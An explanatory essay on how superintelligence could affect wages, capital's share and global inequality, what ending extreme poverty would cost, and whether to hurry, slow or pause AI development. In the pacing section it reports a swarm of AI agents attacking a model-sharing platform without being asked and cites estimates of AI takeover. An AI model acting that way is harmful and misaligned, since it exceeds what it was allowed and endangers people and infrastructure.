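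The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest tenth of the world's people earn more than everyone else combined and own three-quarters of all wealth, while the poorest half own 2%. In every region, the wealthiest tenth own well over half of the wealth. Average income is about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and about €10 a day in sub-Saharan Africa.

Suppose a superintelligence makes average incomes grow by 18% a year in North America and by 5% in sub-Saharan Africa. After ten years, the average income in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from €10 a day to €16, which would lift many people out of extreme poverty. The average income in North America would rise to about €650 a day, going from roughly 13 times the sub-Saharan average to 40 times.

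### What happens to wages when machines can do the work

If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $10, an employer has little reason to pay an accountant more than $10 an hour, unless clients insist on a person. Until now, most machines have needed people to run them, so adding machines has made each worker more productive and pushed wages up. Once machines can run themselves, more of the income goes to whoever owns them.

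In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. In his model, each worker's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because a person who does a job frees computing power for other uses. But they stop growing while the economy continues to expand, so workers' share of national income (the labour share) approaches zero.

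Restrepo still expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI. He also thinks people may keep many of today's jobs, because computing power will be more useful for essential work such as science and energy production. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most work isn't important enough to automate. Keeping those jobs is less reassuring than it sounds, because their pay cannot rise above the cost of automating them.

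Korinek and Suh (2024) are more pessimistic about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, work consists of many small tasks, and AI automates the simplest first. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages once enough tasks are automated. Investment in more machines raises wages as long as production still needs some human work. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster.

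| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

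With the paper's parameter values, the wage after a collapse is about 36% of the starting wage, even though output in the AGI scenarios is growing at 18% a year by then. This result probably differs from Restrepo's partly because workers in Korinek and Suh's model start out with valuable machines that cannot run without them, and full automation removes that advantage.

Scarce land or minerals would worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that natural resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. People could protect wages by reserving some jobs for humans, such as judging and the priesthood, or by slowing automation, but slower automation would reduce output by a growing percentage.

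It is too early to tell from the 2026 labour market which scenario is right. AI has not yet had a large effect on employment, which is what most of the forecasters Todd scored had expected. Stable employment is consistent with both business as usual and the early years of the baseline AGI scenario, when wages are still rising. Job losses in one occupation would also be weak evidence of full automation, because those workers could still move to jobs that AI cannot do. Falling wages across many occupations while output grew quickly would be stronger evidence.

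### A smaller share of a much larger economy

Suppose an economy's output rises from 100 to 1,000 while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 5%. Workers' total income falls from 60 to 50, and the owners' income rises from 40 to 950. A tax of 10% of output would raise 100, as much as the whole economy used to produce.

Now suppose that workers are 90% of the population, that owners pay the whole tax, and that the government divides the money equally among everyone. Workers end up with 140, more than twice their old income, but the average owner's income rises from six times the average worker's to 55 times. A modest tax can therefore make everyone much better off, but restoring the old ratio would take a tax of about 61% of output.

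Workers' earnings depend heavily on the labour share. If it were 20% instead of 5%, workers would earn 200 before any redistribution, over three times as much as before. At 6%, their earnings would stay the same.

### Will the owners of capital end up with nearly everything?

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect labour's share of income to approach zero. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with ten workers gains little from its hundredth lathe, so as the rich accumulated machines, returns fell and wages rose. If the lathes could run themselves, the hundredth would be nearly as useful as the first, and nothing would correct the growing inequality.

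Differences in saving would then lead to much larger differences in wealth. If two equally rich families earn 20% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests 90% of that income while the other reinvests half, the first is about 33 times as rich as the second after 50 years.

Ownership is already very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, while the poorest half hold 1%. Poorer families often hold their wealth in a house, which contributes little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything, could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

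Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing machines and techniques that make underused workers more productive, but this approach helps little if workers are no longer scarce. Natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so owning them would not make up for the loss. The World Bank notes that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work.

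Better education is a less certain remedy for inequality with superintelligence than without it. Sub-Saharan Africa spends about €220 a year per child on education, compared with €9,020 in North America and Oceania, and a good AI tutor could make up for much of the difference. But education raises incomes mainly because employers want educated workers, and they might want fewer of them if a superintelligence could do the same work.

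Critics dispute several parts of this argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but thinks a labour share of zero requires extreme assumptions. Even if machines can replace workers easily, people will keep accumulating machines only as long as the return is high enough. Rapid progress also makes AI hardware obsolete, so it might lose 30% of its value each year. If savers also want a 3% return, capital has to yield 33% a year forever, no matter how much has accumulated. If the yield falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income.

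Albrecht is right that capital receiving most of an economy's income is very different from capital receiving all of it. In the example above, workers would be much richer than before with a capital share of 80%. But a 33% yield may be possible. Capital yields 50% before depreciation in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, though nobody has measured what it would yield in a real one.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks people will still prefer human-made work and human company, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. If people in the tenfold economy spent only 6% of their income on human work, workers would earn as much in total as before. However, most of that money might go to a few famous performers, and former accountants might get very little.

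In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects to the assumption in Trammell and Patel's essay that people stay in control and AI systems respect their property. If that is true, he argues, a very small tax could give everyone a wonderful life, and he would not mind if somebody else owned a galaxy. Patel thinks inequality on that scale would be hard to justify even then. Mowshowitz does accept that great wealth can become political power, which is a good reason to care about the gap even when nobody is poor.

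### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that together have half of the world's poor. It estimates that direct payments could cut the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% for $170 billion a year. Doing the same worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global output, or $318 billion a year according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Blumenstock told The Stanford Daily that people spend twice that much on cosmetics and seven times that much on alcohol (*$170 billion needed to end poverty, Stanford researchers find*).

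If governments knew exactly how far each household was below the poverty line, the same reduction in poverty would cost only about $31 billion in the 23 countries. Instead, they have to estimate this from rough indicators, so they pay some people too much and miss others. A superintelligence could make far better estimates from phone records or satellite images, but only if people were willing to let it use such data.

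Economic growth would make the payments easier to afford. If world output rose tenfold and the cost stayed the same, ending extreme poverty would take 0.03% of output. Development aid is now about a third of 1% of world output. If rich countries kept giving that share, a tenth of their aid would be enough.

The world can already afford to end extreme poverty, so lowering the cost may not be enough. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* calls the cost "a rounding error that the world has simply chosen not to correct", and people who refuse to pay 0.3% might also refuse to pay 0.03%. It is also hard to send money safely to families in a war zone. Still, a lower cost should help persuade at least those voters who worry about what they would have to give up.

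Full automation could also greatly increase the number of people who need support. Suppose the 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day lost all their income, and others had to give each of them $8.30 a day. This would cost up to $11 trillion a year, which is about a tenth of world output today but would be about a hundredth if output grew tenfold. The actual cost would be lower because a dollar buys more in poor countries. A world that rich could afford the support, provided the people with the money agreed to share it.

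### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that the people with power would have little reason to agree. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they think a state that no longer needs workers would serve its citizens less well, much as some oil-rich states neglect theirs. But they put more weight on incentives to invest in people. Once AI does the work, educating people or keeping them healthy no longer makes the economy richer, so the powerful gain less from paying for it. Living standards then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

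Drago and Laine want developers to build technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. They also want governments to bring institutions closer to citizens before citizens lose their bargaining power.

Norway is the best-known counterexample to the comparison with oil. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can survive a change in the source of a government's revenue. But Norway still needs its workers, and most of its economy is not oil, so it is only weak evidence about a state that doesn't need workers.

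Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. While democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They think it is hopeless to try to keep labour essential forever, but suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do great damage, for example with biological weapons.

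That last suggestion is unconvincing. Kulveit pointed out in a comment on the essay that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state afraid of its citizens has a reason to control them more tightly. The argument about democratic redistribution is stronger, but it holds only if voters can still enforce their decisions.

The effect on inequality also depends on the kind of alignment. A superintelligence that obeyed its controllers would make the curse worse if they were a small group, while one that represented the whole population could keep serving people who had nothing to offer in return.

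### Ways to share the gains

Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. Albrecht replies that it would hurt workers for as long as they depend on wages. If savers require a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means capital must earn 10% before tax. People then invest less until returns are that high, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This is a strong objection to a heavy tax now, but a weaker one under full automation, when most people would depend more on payments funded by the tax than on wages.

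Even then, a tax on capital could slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, adding a tax τ on what capital produces gives this annual growth rate:

g = (A(1 − τ) − ρ − δ) / η

A is the yearly yield of capital (50%), ρ is the return people want for waiting (4%), δ is depreciation (10%), and η is people's reluctance to postpone spending (2). Without a tax, growth is 18% a year. A 10% tax lowers it to 15.5%, so output takes 16 years to grow tenfold instead of 14. A 61% tax, the rate that restored the old ratio between owners and workers, lowers growth to under 3%, so output takes about 85 years to grow tenfold.

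These numbers depend on the model, but they show why ending poverty is much easier than keeping incomes equal. Other remedies avoid some of the cost.

| Remedy | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on consumption, paid out equally | Does not discourage saving | Wealth still becomes more concentrated |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Owners cannot move them abroad | Can raise only about 5% of income |
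| Large inheritance taxes | Probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes | Raise little if rich people stop dying |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Citizens receive income from capital directly | Governments must get the shares, and may misuse them |
| Universal basic income | Misses nobody and needs little information | Costs about five times as much as targeted payments |

Public ownership would probably work best if governments began early, because buying a large stake would be much harder after AI companies had become very valuable. In the tenfold economy, a fund that owned a tenth of all capital would receive 95 a year, almost as much as the 10% tax would raise. Bostrom has proposed merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, regulated like utilities, which would let ordinary investors buy shares. But people with no savings would still need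 someone to give them shares.

The World Inequality Lab proposes a global minimum tax on billionaires and people worth more than 100 million, which it estimates would raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of world output. Even the lower figure is more than the estimated cost of ending extreme poverty.

Capital is easy to move, though, and automation would make it easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and starts reinvesting all the earnings in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in just over eight years. At 100% a year, it would take less than one year. A country that attracted enough capital might also outgrow its rivals and ignore their threats. A superintelligence could help governments detect tax evasion and check that others were keeping an agreement, but governments would first have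 to sign one.

National taxes also do little for people in countries with few AI companies to tax. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites research showing that countries with average incomes below $2,000 a year could not end extreme poverty even with a 50% tax on what their residents earn above $10 a day. If most AI profits go to a few rich countries, ending poverty elsewhere would depend on whether their voters are willing to send money abroad every year to people whose work they no longer need.

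## Do the possible benefits justify hurrying, slowing down or waiting?

If a superintelligence could prevent even some of the world's deaths, every year without one costs lives. People draw very different conclusions from this:

- Hurry, because people are dying in the meantime.
- Slow down, because the benefits depend on alignment, and a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
- Stop working on today's problems, because superintelligence will solve them.

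### The case for hurrying

About 60 million people die each year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that a death is "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented it but someone held the AI back. Bostrom (2026) argues more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die without some large advance in medicine. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

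Some people also give climate change as a reason to hurry. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. He may be right about the goals, but each tonne of carbon dioxide does further damage even after the world has missed them. A year of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02°C of warming, so if superintelligence could end emissions, a year's delay would add roughly that much. Climate change is therefore a weak reason to take large risks to get superintelligence a year sooner.

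Some people also want to hurry because they fear that an authoritarian state will build superintelligence first. This is a reason to stay ahead of rivals, but it justifies going at full speed only if the lead is small and rivals can't steal the technology.

### How much risk is a year worth?

If superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, then during a one-year delay 0.75% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would die who could have been saved. For people now alive, the delay is therefore worth it if it cuts the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

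The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths | 0.75 |
| It has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise prevents all deaths | 0.6 |
| It postpones each death by ten years | 0.15 |
| It prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 |
| It prevents all deaths, and ten future people count for each person now alive | 0.07 |

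With a 20% chance of disaster, hurrying has only an 80% chance of saving the 60 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.8 × 0.75. If superintelligence only postpones deaths by ten years, each person who dies because of a delay loses ten years of life. In an extinction, the average person would lose those ten years and about 40 more, so the threshold is 0.75 × 10/50. In the last row, the loss from extinction is 88 billion lives instead of 8 billion.

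Slow trials and factories make less difference than one might expect. If cures reach patients eight years after superintelligence arrives, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the cures by a year, unless people use the extra time to prepare. More lives would be lost in a longer delay. A ten-year delay would lose about 600 million, so it would have to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points to be justified.

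Many experts put the risk far above these thresholds. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving 10% over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should accept a year's delay even if it lowers the risk only to 49%. But if the risk is 0.5%, removing it entirely would not justify a year's delay in preventing all deaths. People who agree on the value of a life can therefore disagree about whether to hurry.

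The threshold also depends on a person's age. Someone who cared only about their own survival would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by at least their chance of dying within that year, which is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and roughly 9% for an 85-year-old. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early superintelligence, so giving their interests extra weight favours a shorter wait. He acknowledges that many old people would accept a later date for the sake of their grandchildren.

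If the future could contain vastly more people than the present, 60 million deaths hardly affect the calculation. Waiting is still risky, because something else could destroy humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.3% chance of doing so each year, superintelligence would remove them, and a year of safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 3%, when another year of work would reduce it by only 0.3 percentage points, as much as the other dangers add. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the other dangers are only a tenth as large, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI is about 0.3%.

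### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

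This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33.3%.

People can also wait for safer AI, and this changes the result a great deal. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is how fast safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero.

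Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, or one in 40, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because so many are young. The actual rate is the better choice for a decision about the next few years. The table applies his formula to both rates.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at 0.75% |
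|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at higher rates as they age. Even so, much of the model's case for moving quickly comes from a death rate more than three times the current one.

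Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and mostly measures those by the length and quality of their lives. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse his paper's narrow view all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out.

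Another reader pointed out that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Others suggested extending life through ordinary medicine, which Bostrom agreed would make a longer wait reasonable. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading of the paper fits "swift to harbor" better than "slow to berth".

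### Slowing down now or later

Amodei used to think that slowing AI made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

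Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how much an extra year would reduce it, but the required cut of 0.75 points is small if the risk is anywhere near 10%. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then adds limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

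In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his September essay, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A speed limit could help it keep its lead, so governments have good reason to set the limit themselves.

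In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says he wants to halt further work on algorithms now, until companies can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its models becoming dangerous could no longer risk slowing down. He puts the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

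This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice. A late pause may improve safety more per month than an early one, but a company can pause late only if nobody is about to overtake it. Lifland and colleagues share Christiano's worry about theft. They call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally a pause followed by an international agreement.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They then develop more capable AI slowly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduce the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would mean up to 600 million additional deaths by the earlier calculation. The actual number would probably be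 lower, because weaker AI could still improve medicine during those ten years. The authors expect the current race to end in extinction or a permanent concentration of power, so a 7.5-point cut in risk looks small to them.

Others want a ban with no fixed end date. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and many thousands of others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

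### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a pause could shift AI development to military projects or less cautious countries, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause when it matters. Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If the computing power available for training grew fourfold a year during a two-year pause, the first training runs afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last ones before it. Progress might then be more sudden than without a pause. An agreement that also limited chips would avoid this, but it would need stricter inspections.

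Enforcement has its own dangers. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute between Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wants a pause in training the most advanced models, and Max Hodak, a founder of brain-implant companies. Hodak said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems likely if dangerous models can run on ordinary computers, but less so while training requires large data centres, which inspectors can find much more easily. International cooperation would still be hard to get. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about when AI will take over research, agreed in their debate for Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

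Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. She also thinks that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much. Nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that a pause would end, since many countries have held back a useful technology for decades. But a pause that lasted too long would be easier to correct than extinction.

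Extra time would need to go into more than alignment. Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that even an obedient superintelligence could do great harm in the wrong hands. If a year's delay made a superintelligence more obedient but left a dictator in control of it, the delay might lower the risk of extinction without making the promised benefits any more likely.

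### Should people stop working on today's problems?

Bed nets are worth buying even if superintelligence will eventually cure malaria. The disease kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. If a cure were certain to arrive in five years, about three million people would still die before then, and nets and existing vaccines could save many of them.

Superintelligence might not solve present problems, and forecasts for AGI differ by decades, so working on those problems now is a kind of insurance. Suppose a malaria programme would save 1,000 lives a year for 20 years, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of ending malaria after five years but otherwise does nothing about it for 20. The programme would save 5,000 lives in the first case and 20,000 in the second, an average of 12,500.

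Early superintelligence would reduce the value of slow projects more than that of quick ones. A new medical school might save nobody for ten years, then 2,000 people a year for the next ten. Over the full twenty years it would also save 20,000 people, but under the same assumptions the average is only 10,000. So someone who expects superintelligence soon has a reason to prefer projects that help quickly, but not a reason to give up.

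A better argument for changing jobs or donations is that AI safety may need the money more. It costs roughly $5,000 to save a life by preventing malaria, so $1 billion saves about 200,000 people. Spending $1 billion on alignment research would save as many people now alive, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether a research programme has achieved such a small reduction, while trials have shown that bed nets save lives. It makes sense for some people to move into AI safety, but if everyone working on malaria did so, many would be poor at the new job and more children would die of malaria.

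### Measures that help on any timeline

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Several present measures pass this test.

| Measure | If superintelligence arrives around 2030 | If it arrives after 2050, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets and malaria vaccines | Save people who would die before it arrives | Save lives for decades |
| Cleaner indoor air and stocks of masks | Protect people while AI makes attacks easier | Also protect against natural pandemics |
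| Clean power and new transmission lines | Leave less carbon dioxide to remove | Prevent much of the warming |
| Reliable systems for paying poor households | Can distribute new wealth quickly | Reduce poverty with today's money |
| Better security at AI companies | Makes a late pause more practical | Protects weaker models from theft and misuse |

Other choices depend more on timing. A fusion programme that expects its first power station in 2045 is worth much less if superintelligence could design a better station in 2031. Governments most urgently need a procedure for pausing AI if superintelligence is close. They could prepare one now at little cost by deciding who can order a pause, which data centres inspectors may enter and what evidence would justify starting again.
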